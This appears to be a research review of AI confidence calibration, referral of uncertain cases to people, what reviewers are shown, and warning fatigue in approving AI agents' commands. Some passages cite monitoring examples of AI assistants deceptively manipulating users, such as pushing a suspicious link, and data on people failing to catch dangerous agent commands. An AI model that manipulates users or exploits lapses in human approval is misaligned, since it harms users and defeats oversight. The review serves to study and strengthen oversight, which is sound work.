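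*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate calibrator that examines the agent's whole run instead of only its final output. The paper reports better calibration and discrimination than existing methods, including on kinds of tasks the calibrator was not trained on. The training data takes a lot of work to produce, because each example is a complete run that someone has to mark as a success or failure.

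Another option is to use task results to train the agent to report its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model state at each step how confident it was that the whole task would succeed, and rewarded it for matching the outcome. In simulated household tasks, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not fall.

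The agent mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A confidence score like this could help an operator decide which tasks to give the agent, but it would be a weak guide to when to interrupt an attempt.

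## When the model is unsure, what should the person who takes over see?

Developers can use a confidence score for referral (most researchers call this deferral) without showing the score to anyone. The model abstains on doubtful cases, and a person decides them. The designer has to choose whether to show that person the model's best guess, the material the model found, a note that the model abstained, or only the case itself.

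### Which cases to refer

The simplest method is a threshold. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used one to sort photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of these photographs contain no animal. A model scored each one from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal), and the system referred a photograph to a person if its score fell between two cut-offs. The researchers chose the cut-offs by trying many pairs and using labels from past volunteers to estimate the combined accuracy of people and the model. More referrals would have raised the estimate further, but people's time is limited, so the researchers settled on referring 1% of photographs.

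Referral does not help just because the model is unsure. If *q* is the share of cases referred, *h* is people's accuracy on those cases and *a* is the model's accuracy on the same cases, then overall accuracy changes by

*q* × (*h* − *a*).

People therefore have to beat the model on the referred cases, and it makes no difference how they compare on the rest.

A confidence threshold decides which questions go to a person using only the model's confidence. An alternative called learning to defer also uses a prediction of how well the person will do. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions about contracts and 80% of questions about local buses, while a clerk is right on 50% and 95%. With equal numbers of each, the model alone gets 70% right. A threshold of 70% confidence sends the clerk the contract questions, and accuracy falls to 65%. A system that had learned where the clerk does well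 would send the bus questions instead, and accuracy would rise to 77.5%.

Such a system needs a record of people's past answers, and the record can go out of date. Jain and colleagues point out that the standard methods treat human ability as fixed, although it changes with practice and with the help people get.

### Referring doubtful sentences

Threshold referral clearly worked in a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The experiment used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, each with a reference label based on the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. The AI fact-checker searched the web and rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual online raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the raters who saw each sentence, about five or six on average, was right 80.6% of the time.

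On each of 280 sentences, at most 62% of the AI's usable runs agreed on a rating. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, while the raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%.

| | AI decides everything | People decide the 280 doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 280 doubtful sentences | about 169 | about 200 |
| Correct among the other 1,638 | about 1,513 | about 1,513 |
| Correct in total | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

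The formula gives the same answer. The doubtful sentences were 14.6% of the total, and people's lead on them was 10.8 points, so the gain was about 1.6 points.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

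The gain also took roughly two hours of rating for each net error corrected. Raters completed about 25 ratings an hour, so five or six ratings of one sentence took about 13 minutes, and referral corrected a net 31 errors in 280 sentences. That much time may be worth spending on labels used to train or evaluate a model that millions of people use, but few people would spend it checking a single chatbot answer.

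### What the raters saw

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They split a pool of raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work:

- the web searches it had run and their results
- the quotations it had selected as evidence
- its reasoning about each claim in the sentence
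- its judgment of whether the sentence was accurate
- its confidence, as a label and a percentage

One group saw two complete write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a debate. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for five of the ten groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row rather than reported.

| Shown to raters | Overall | When the AI's judgment was right | When it was wrong |
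|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Only search results with quoted evidence raised overall accuracy significantly. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgments made people more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Showing people the judgment with a confidence score also led them to follow the AI's errors. When they saw the judgment alone, this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

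Evidence may work better than the AI's verdict because it remains useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A rater can read a quotation about vitamin C in strawberries and redo the calculation, but has less reason to do so if the screen already shows the label "accurate".

The benefit of evidence is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers compared nine displays with unaided work, so they had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting at least one significant result even if no display had any effect. Evidence also did not do significantly better than most of the other displays. When the researchers offered raters a bonus for accuracy, those with evidence scored 72.4% and those without it scored 68.9%, which was not a significant difference. The bonus did not stop raters from following the AI's errors.

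### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and overall accuracy with referral rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters.

Some of that rise probably came from practice. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, and the later run was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a final round, raters from the same pool scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences without help, close to the 75.1% that individual raters had scored with evidence. The total with referral was 90.3% for unaided raters and 90.5% for those with evidence, so evidence no longer made a real difference.

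The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Better raters had less to gain from the AI when it was right but could still lose accuracy when it was wrong. A team that tests a display on newcomers may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

### Two suggested answers

In the 2026 follow-up by Xu and colleagues, combining people's answers with the AI's raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. On 122 questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence, it was right 37.7% of the time, while people working alone were right only 28.4% of the time. Simply referring these questions to people would therefore have lowered accuracy.

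People who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3% of the time, about as often as the model. Most of the benefit therefore came from raising people's accuracy to the model's level.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain | 17.4 points | 5.3 points (not significant) |

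Xu and colleagues see this pattern as evidence of over-reliance. When the model was wrong, 61% of people's answers still followed its suggestion, and people tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right. But accuracy on those questions did not fall, whereas it did fall in the fact-checking experiment when raters saw the AI's reasoning and judgments. With so few questions, the change in accuracy when the model was wrong could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 13 points. The result shows that two suggestions did little to help people catch the model's errors, but it doesn't show that they made people worse at it.

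In another method, the model broke each question into smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was below 80%. This seemed to help with questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on every question about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a suspicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds. None of them was about the tutor's behaviour, so a person answering them couldn't correct the model's mistake.

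Confidence was also about no better than chance for choosing which deception cases to refer (AUROC about 0.50). The type of case might be a better guide. In one set of transcripts, people tended to catch social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing a user to find a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. A learned system could use such differences, although these examples come from a few transcripts.

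### The case for showing the prediction

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) is more favourable to showing people the model's assessment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned money for accuracy and learned the right answer after each statement. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities.

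The researchers first showed 1,501 people the AI's probability for every statement and measured how accurate people were at each value. Call the AI's probability that a statement is true *x*, and people's accuracy when they see it *V*(*x*). If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The AI should therefore decide whenever

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

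At *x* = 0.5 the AI could only guess, while people were right about 62% of the time. People were more accurate than the AI for values between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range they would have done better if they had followed the AI, but they often overruled it. The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and refer the rest to people.

*V* was roughly U-shaped, lowest where the AI was least informative. When a curve bends upwards like this, people do better on average if they see the exact probability for each case than if they see only the average for a group of cases. The calculation therefore favoured showing the AI's prediction on every referred case.

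The researchers tested these conclusions on a new group, who judged 40 statements each.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's prediction helped when they had to judge every case. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people judged only the rest, showing the prediction added only 0.2 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.44). The nominally best policy was to refer uncertain cases to people and show them the prediction, but almost all of its advantage came from the referral.

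### Why the two fact-checking experiments differ

Agarwal and colleagues' average results are closer to Jain and colleagues' than their advice suggests. The first paper seems to recommend showing the AI's view on doubtful cases, and the second seems to warn against it. In Jain and colleagues' DeepMind experiment, too, most displays that included the AI's judgment left inexperienced raters' overall accuracy about the same. The harm appeared only when the researchers separated the sentences the AI had judged correctly from those it had misjudged. Agarwal and colleagues report an average over both kinds, so some people in their experiment may also have followed the AI's errors.

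The displays also differed. A participant who sees "0.55" learns that the AI is very unsure and still has to find the answer, while a rater who sees a verdict, a chain of reasoning and a list of sources has a complete argument they can accept. The time people spent fits this explanation. Showing the AI's probability saved them about seven seconds per statement when it was above 0.75, but only one second when it was between 0.25 and 0.75.

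The participants' own information may also matter. They could search the web in this experiment and GPT-4o could not, so they could find facts it lacked. They also gave their own findings too much weight. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI. People who trust themselves too much are less likely to be misled by a weak hint. DeepMind's AI had already searched the web and could cite what it found, which probably made its mistakes more convincing.

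Finally, the participants who judged Wikipedia statements saw the right answer each time, so they could learn when to ignore the AI. Jain and colleagues describe no such feedback. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so we cannot tell which mattered most. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test showing evidence without a prediction, the display that helped DeepMind's raters.

Better models leave fewer cases worth referring to a person. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements worth referring would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation from 2.3 points to 0.4. The estimate assumes that people would do as well on statements GPT-5.6 Sol rates at 0.5 as on those GPT-4o rated at 0.5. That may be optimistic, because statements the better model still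 rates at 0.5 are probably harder for people too. The reference labels also make the estimate less certain. The researchers examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and traced 12 to a wrong or ambiguous label.

### Should people know that the model abstained?

Bondi and colleagues tested four messages that could accompany a referred case. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs that the system had referred, 20 with each message. For each photograph, participants said whether an animal was present. The last two accuracy figures are calculated from averages in the paper.

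| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model abstained | 61.9% |
| No message | 58.4% |
| The model abstained, but predicts an animal (or no animal) | about 59% |
| The model predicts an animal (or no animal) | about 56.5% |

Telling people that the model had abstained made them more accurate, and telling them what it would have predicted made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that people who knew a photograph was difficult looked at it more carefully, but did not measure how long people spent looking.

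The prediction lowered people's accuracy because the photographs that were hard for the model were also hard for them. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing and more easily influenced, and the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

The size of the harm depends on how often the model is right. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that its predictions were right exactly half the time. In the full set of referred photographs, the model was right 57.7% of the time, and at that rate the loss from showing its prediction would have been about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. If the gain from each right prediction and the loss from each wrong one stayed the same, showing predictions would start to help once the model was right on more than 63% of the referred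 cases. The best display may therefore depend on where the designer sets the threshold, because with a higher threshold the model refers more cases in which its prediction is right.

The researchers doubt that the same messages would work everywhere, and a later study of doctors and other clinicians supports that doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. An AI model scored each condition separately. For one group, the system hid its wrong scores and a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The other group saw every score. The table covers the conditions whose scores the system hid or would have hidden.

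| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's scores shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad scores undid the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The overall drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model abstained.

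They may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Each of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this, but that is easy to forget when the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure. The visible score may also have drawn their attention away from the other conditions. Neither problem could arise with the photographs, where there was only one question and the model gave no other information about it.

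Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests experience might help, although the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. All the clinicians did their unaided cases first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors.

A message such as "heart failure: not assessed, still to be ruled out" might prevent the misreading, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test one. Their results suggest that developers should not assume a person who takes over from an AI will decide just as they would have without it, an assumption built into many simulations of referral.

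### Judging before the AI does

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, in which people never see the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. Because disagreement triggers the second opinion, this method can catch errors the AI makes with high confidence, which a confidence threshold would let through.

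The researchers simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects including skin cancer and fake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was correct and a person disagreed with it, that person adopted its advice only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

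However, the second person was worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes. The procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more accurate when it was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases. With those differences, the advantage would disappear if the AI were right only about 53% of the time, which is not far below the figures for the doubtful sentences and photographs. The method therefore seems better suited to a whole workload than to the cases a threshold has already picked out.

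It also saves no human work. Someone has to judge every case, and in the simulations, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

### When only the hard cases arrive

Referral usually reduces workload, but by less than the drop in cases suggests. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut the photographs a conservation team reviews from about 109,000 a month to about 1,000, and the time needed from 302 hours to 3. They allow ten seconds for every photograph, although they estimate that an easy one takes about one second. If the photographs that aren't referred take one second each, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, and the referred 1% would account for roughly 9% of that time.

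Referred cases do not always take longer. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, when the AI took the statements it was confident about, people handled a little under half of the total, and their total time fell by a little more than half. The help shown to reviewers can also add time. Every form of help in the DeepMind experiment slowed raters down, and raters who saw only search results were the slowest. A manager who plans staffing from the average time per case could easily leave reviewers too little time for each referral.

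Referral also changes the mix of cases. About 30% of all the Serengeti photographs contain an animal, compared with 46% of the referred ones. A volunteer used to the full set might say "empty" too often when switched to referred photographs. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by telling people what share of the referred statements were true, and a workplace system could do the same using its records.

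Reviewers' accuracy on referred cases will look poor even if the reviewers are good. The DeepMind raters' majority vote was right on 80.6% of all the sentences but only 71.3% of the referred ones. An organisation that judged the raters only by the second figure might blame them for the difficulty of the cases.

The effect on skill is harder to predict. Berger and colleagues cite concerns that people who rely on AI advice will lose the ability to decide without it. With referral, people still make decisions themselves, but they stop seeing the ordinary cases from which newcomers learn what is normal. Between the second and third rounds of the DeepMind experiment, unaided accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. But those raters had also worked on easy sentences, and the improvement may partly reflect which raters stayed in the pool. None of these experiments followed people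 for months while they saw only hard cases.

An organisation could mix a random sample of the model's confident cases into each reviewer's queue. Reviewers would keep some practice on ordinary work, and the organisation would find out how often the model is confidently wrong. These cases would have to look like any others, because labelling them as confident would encourage reviewers to approve them without checking carefully.

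## When do people stop heeding warnings and approval requests?

Referral tends to leave reviewers with the hard cases, but operators who approve an AI agent's commands see almost only harmless ones. After many warnings or requests that prove unnecessary, people may pay less attention to the next one, a decline known as warning fatigue. Weather forecasters have long worried about one form of it, the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less willing to act on later warnings.

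### False alarms in the road-salting game

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, looked for this effect in the road-salting game to explain why correct advice on when to salt had helped players little in earlier experiments. On the 60 nights with the more accurate forecasts, players were advised to salt 42 times, and the roads did not freeze on 25 of those nights. LeClerc reports that players followed the advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it.

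In the new experiment, salt cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Players who received advice were told to salt when the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was the correct 20% for some and 10%, 30% or 40% for others. About half of these players also saw the probability of freezing, and a control group saw only a forecast temperature. The analysis covers 354 students.

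The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The table shows how the advice changed with each threshold. The last two columns can be calculated from the other columns and the prices in the game.

| Advice to salt when the chance was at least | Nights with that advice | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Freezes without a warning | Total cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0.68 | 0 | $56,000 |
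| 20% | 45 | 29 | 0.64 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 0.53 | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% removed 21 false alarms but added nine missed freezes. The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, fell only from 0.64 to 0.53 because the higher threshold also removed correct warnings.

The next table shows how players responded. A compliance score of 1.00 means that players matched the advice no more often than the control group, who never saw it.

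| Threshold | Expected cost per night: advice only | Advice and probability | Trust (1 to 6): advice only | Advice and probability | Compliance: advice only | Advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,084 | $1,028 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | $1,050 | $991 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | $1,033 | $994 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | $1,042 | $997 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

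In both formats, trust rose as false alarms became rarer, and decisions were worst with the 10% threshold. But among players who saw only advice, reducing false alarms further by raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the 20% advice significantly improved decisions and compliance, and the rise in trust was close to significant.

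LeClerc suggests that missed freezes began, at the 40% threshold, to discourage players from following the advice. Players also had good reason to disregard that advice, so their low compliance was not a problem. Following it exactly would have had an expected cost of about $1,138 a night, and players who saw only advice did better than that by using their own judgment.

More than half of the warnings in the experiment were false even at the highest threshold, so it provides little evidence about a system whose warnings are nearly always right, or one in which only one request in a thousand matters.

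### Warnings against the usual choice

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared recommendations with probabilities more directly. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying for protection and risking a loss of 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied by round and averaged 50%. For half the students, protection cost 75 tokens, so taking the risk was the better choice unless the chance of a loss exceeded 75%. The table shows how often these students chose correctly with each kind of forecast.

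| Forecast shown | Took the risk when they should have | Paid for protection when they should have |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 22% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 62% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Recommendations worked best when they confirmed the usual choice, and probabilities worked best when the student needed to depart from it. The other half of the students could buy protection for 25 tokens, and usually did. For them, recommendations worked best when buying was the right choice and probabilities worked best when it was not, so a general attitude to risk cannot explain the pattern. An operator who approves commands resembles the students in the table, because the usual choice is to go ahead and a warning is a reason to stop.

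False alarms seem to account for part of the difference. Bolton and Katok counted a forecast as a false alarm whenever the choice it implied turned out badly. They estimate that when a forecast favoured departing from the usual choice, each earlier false alarm cut the odds that students would do so by about 5% if they saw probabilities and about 9% if they saw only recommendations. Students also improved with practice, which partly hid this effect.

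A follow-up with 118 students found little sign that explaining the rule behind the recommendations could replace the probability. This agrees with LeClerc's earlier result for salting advice.

The cry-wolf effect also appears outside student samples, though it can be small. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) studied 2,000 people in the UK, who received 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons. An extreme season wiped out the points unless the person had bought protection. Everyone saw the probability of an extreme season, along with a warning if it was 60% or higher.

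For nine seasons, one group received forecasts that often overstated the risk, so about 58% of their warnings were false, compared with about a quarter for people who received accurate forecasts. In the tenth season, all the forecasts were accurate. After a warning, people who had previously received the overstated forecasts offered an average of 305 points for protection, while those who had always received accurate ones offered 330. False alarms in the early seasons mattered about as much as recent ones, so their effect did not fade quickly.

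The stated probability influenced people's offers more than the history of false alarms did. People who had seen many false alarms still offered more when the probability was higher. A third group, whose forecasts had missed many extreme seasons, offered 349 points after a warning, more than either of the other groups. Missed events had made them more cautious, which does not fit LeClerc's suggestion that misses discourage compliance.

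### Tornado warnings outside the laboratory

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they should be a good test of whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. The results are mixed.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. However, casualty records do not show whether people heard a warning or what they did about it.

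In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area and asked what they had done. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took protective action were about 18% lower. Yet people knew little about the actual ratio. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a ratio above 50%. These ratings did not predict whether people took protective action.

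If people hardly notice false alarms, it is unclear how those alarms could wear down their trust. Perhaps people learn from experience even if they can't say how often alarms are false. Counties with many false alarms may also have different storms, housing or local warning practices. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the same link. It used four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states. People guessed that about 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms, when the average for their counties was about 87%. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action.

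People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting on warnings. Acting may be what made them think so, since someone who has gone to the basement has more reason to notice that no tornado came. People expected to feel more relief than anger after a false alarm. About 58% agreed that they would then be more likely to heed future warnings, and 55% that they would look for more information before acting.

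These surveys could easily have missed a real effect. They relied on people's memories and predictions of their own behaviour. The counties also averaged only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so a single tornado could change a county's ratio considerably. For about 30% of participants, every warning in their county had been a false alarm.

### Why the laboratory and the field differ

Players in the laboratory learned the outcome of every decision, so they could hardly miss a false alarm. The National Weather Service does not announce that a tornado warning was false, and people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a storm knocks down trees two miles away, some residents will think the warning was right even though no tornado touched down.

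The players also received dozens of warnings in one sitting, whereas a typical county in the southeastern surveys had two or three a year, which gives people little chance to get used to them.

The stakes also differ between sheltering and the salting game. Death is far worse than a few minutes in a basement, so the cost-loss threshold for sheltering is very low. People can think it sensible to shelter every time even if they know that most warnings are false. In the salting game, the loss was only five times the cost of the precaution, so wasted salt was a serious expense.

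Finally, experimenters can randomly assign people different rates of false alarms, but field studies can't randomise which counties have tornadoes. The experiments are therefore better evidence that false alarms can change behaviour, though the field studies tell us more about how much false alarms matter for tornadoes.

People outside the laboratory can also check whether a warning is real before deciding whether to obey it. In Carnation, a town with a history of false siren alarms, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. LeClerc cites several experiments in which people responded more slowly to less reliable alarms. Checking is reasonable when there is time, but a delay of a few minutes could be fatal in a flood.

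Approval prompts for AI agents combine features of both settings. They arrive at least as often as warnings did in the salting game, but operators may not learn for weeks that a command they approved did harm.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

The most direct evidence on approval prompts comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026 to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, though approving it did not run anything dangerous.

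Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 that the check allowed, so asking people to approve everything the check had passed would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with warning fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session.

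The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and had already invested in the automatic check. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a deleted file or leaked password would not have affected them. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway because they assumed it could do no harm there. Developers working on their own projects would probably be more careful, but nobody has measured how much more.

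The fall over the session may also have more than one cause. Testers who had seen more than 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start, or may have been doing different tasks. To rule this out, the study would have had to place the dangerous command at random points, and Anthropic does not say in its description whether the study did.

A detection rate should also be weighed against the number of harmless commands blocked, since a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report that number for the study. The comparison with people is still striking, because the testers rejected so few dangerous commands that the time they spent on approvals cannot have added much safety.

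The prompts showed a command without any estimate of its risk, so the study shows how people handle bare requests for permission. It does not show whether a probability or a well-chosen warning would have made them stop.

Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are consistent with this, with users approving 97% of prompts but rejecting 39% of plans. Users evidently will say no when a question engages them. But they also have more reasons to reject a plan, since they may want a different design or a smaller change. Rejecting a plan for those reasons does not show that the user would notice a dangerous command in it.

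### Distrust, habit and rarity

An operator may approve a dangerous command for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Distrust is a judgment about the source of a warning. Someone who has seen many false alarms concludes that the next one is probably false too. Bolton and Katok's results are consistent with this, since false alarms did more damage when the forecast included no uncertainty. A permission prompt is a little different because it means that a command needs approval, not that the command is dangerous. Operators may still come to treat it as a warning that is always wrong.

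An operator could believe that prompts are important and still click "approve" out of habit before reading one, because the last 50 looked the same and needed the same response. Anthropic thinks many of its users do this. Habit would explain the decline during its study, but so would tiredness or growing distrust. All the earlier prompts were presumably harmless, so the number of prompts and the number of false alarms rose together. An experiment could separate their effects by keeping the number of prompts the same and varying how many deserved a refusal.

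When dangerous commands are rare, approving commands without reading them is sometimes reasonable. For the developer described earlier, spending half a minute reading a command is worthwhile only if the chance that it will cause ten hours of repairs exceeds one in 1,200. Suppose that two commands in 10,000 are dangerous and the prompts give no clue which. Reading all 10,000 would take about 83 hours and prevent at most 20 hours of repairs, so this developer would be right not to read them. A developer whose agent could delete a company's main database would face a far larger loss and should read every command.

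Experience can also lead people to underestimate a rare danger. If two in every 10,000 commands are dangerous, a developer who has approved 1,000 prompts has about an 82% chance of never having seen one. LeClerc describes evidence that people judge rare events to be less likely when they learn about them from experience than when someone tells them the odds. After months of harmless prompts, a developer may therefore believe the risk is close to zero, even if the potential harm is serious enough to justify guarding against it.

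### Fewer prompts

Designers can respond to warning fatigue by asking less often, but the result depends heavily on which prompts they remove. In the salting game, simply raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed events, and compliance may hardly change. US forecasters have made a similar trade-off. Lim and colleagues note that the false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings has fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes detected and the time people have to react.

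Dropping prompts for commands that cannot do harm, such as reading a public file, would avoid this trade-off because it would reduce interruptions without hiding any danger. But there is only weak evidence that it would make people more careful with the remaining prompts. Even the least tired testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

If designers don't remove needless prompts, users will do it themselves, and less selectively. Anthropic found that 62% of its coding agent's users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Many users had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program without asking, which allows it to do almost anything. Because prompts take up users' time, showing more of them can result in less oversight.

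### Graded warnings

A graded system uses stronger warnings for greater dangers, so that an urgent warning does not look like a routine one. Tornadoes illustrate the case for grading. Tornadoes rated EF-3 or higher, whose winds can destroy well-built houses, made up less than 2.5% of US tornadoes from 2014 to 2023 but caused 76.5% of the deaths. Forecasters can use the phrase "tornado emergency" for the most dangerous tornadoes.

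There is little evidence that a different label alone changes what people do. *Tornadoes Without Warning* surveyed 287 Knox County residents after a storm for which forecasters had issued a severe thunderstorm warning marked "tornado possible". The extra phrase seems to have had little effect on how likely people thought a tornado was. More people received this warning than an earlier tornado watch, probably because it also carried a tag for destructive damage, which set off an alert on their phones. The warning's labels may have affected how it reached people more than how they understood it.

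An agent could similarly save harmless requests in a list for later review and interrupt the operator only for serious ones. This might break the habit of clicking through identical prompts. None of the studies described here tested approval requests sorted this way, and the benefit would depend on whether the system could tell which requests were serious.

### Stated probabilities

Adding a probability has the most consistent experimental support. It improved decisions and compliance in the salting game. In Bolton and Katok's game, it helped people depart from the usual choice, and it reduced the harm done by false alarms. In the larger UK experiment, people kept responding to stated probabilities even after many false alarms.

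All this evidence concerns fairly common events. The chance of freezing ranged from 8% to 51% in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, and the chance of a loss averaged 50% in Bolton and Katok's. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer. A display might correctly give a command a 0.9% chance of doing harm, about ten times the one-in-1,200 threshold, and an operator could still think that chance too small to bother with. Many salting players did the same when they saw a chance of freezing just above the threshold for salting.

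People might heed warnings more if the risk is stated relative to normal. LeClerc describes medical research in which figures such as "six times the usual risk" led people to take more precautions, including some they did not need. An operator might respond more to "45 times as risky as a typical command" than to "0.9% risk", although both could describe the same command. Relative figures would also make it easier to frighten people over very small risks.

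UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises organisations that issue warnings to be open about past false alarms, as a way to limit scepticism. LeClerc cites a study in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could see the cause. But explaining the general rule behind a recommendation did not work in either of the forecasting experiments that tried it. An agent may do better to explain the particular alarm, for example by saying that a command triggered a warning because it would delete files that have no backup.

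### Review of whole plans

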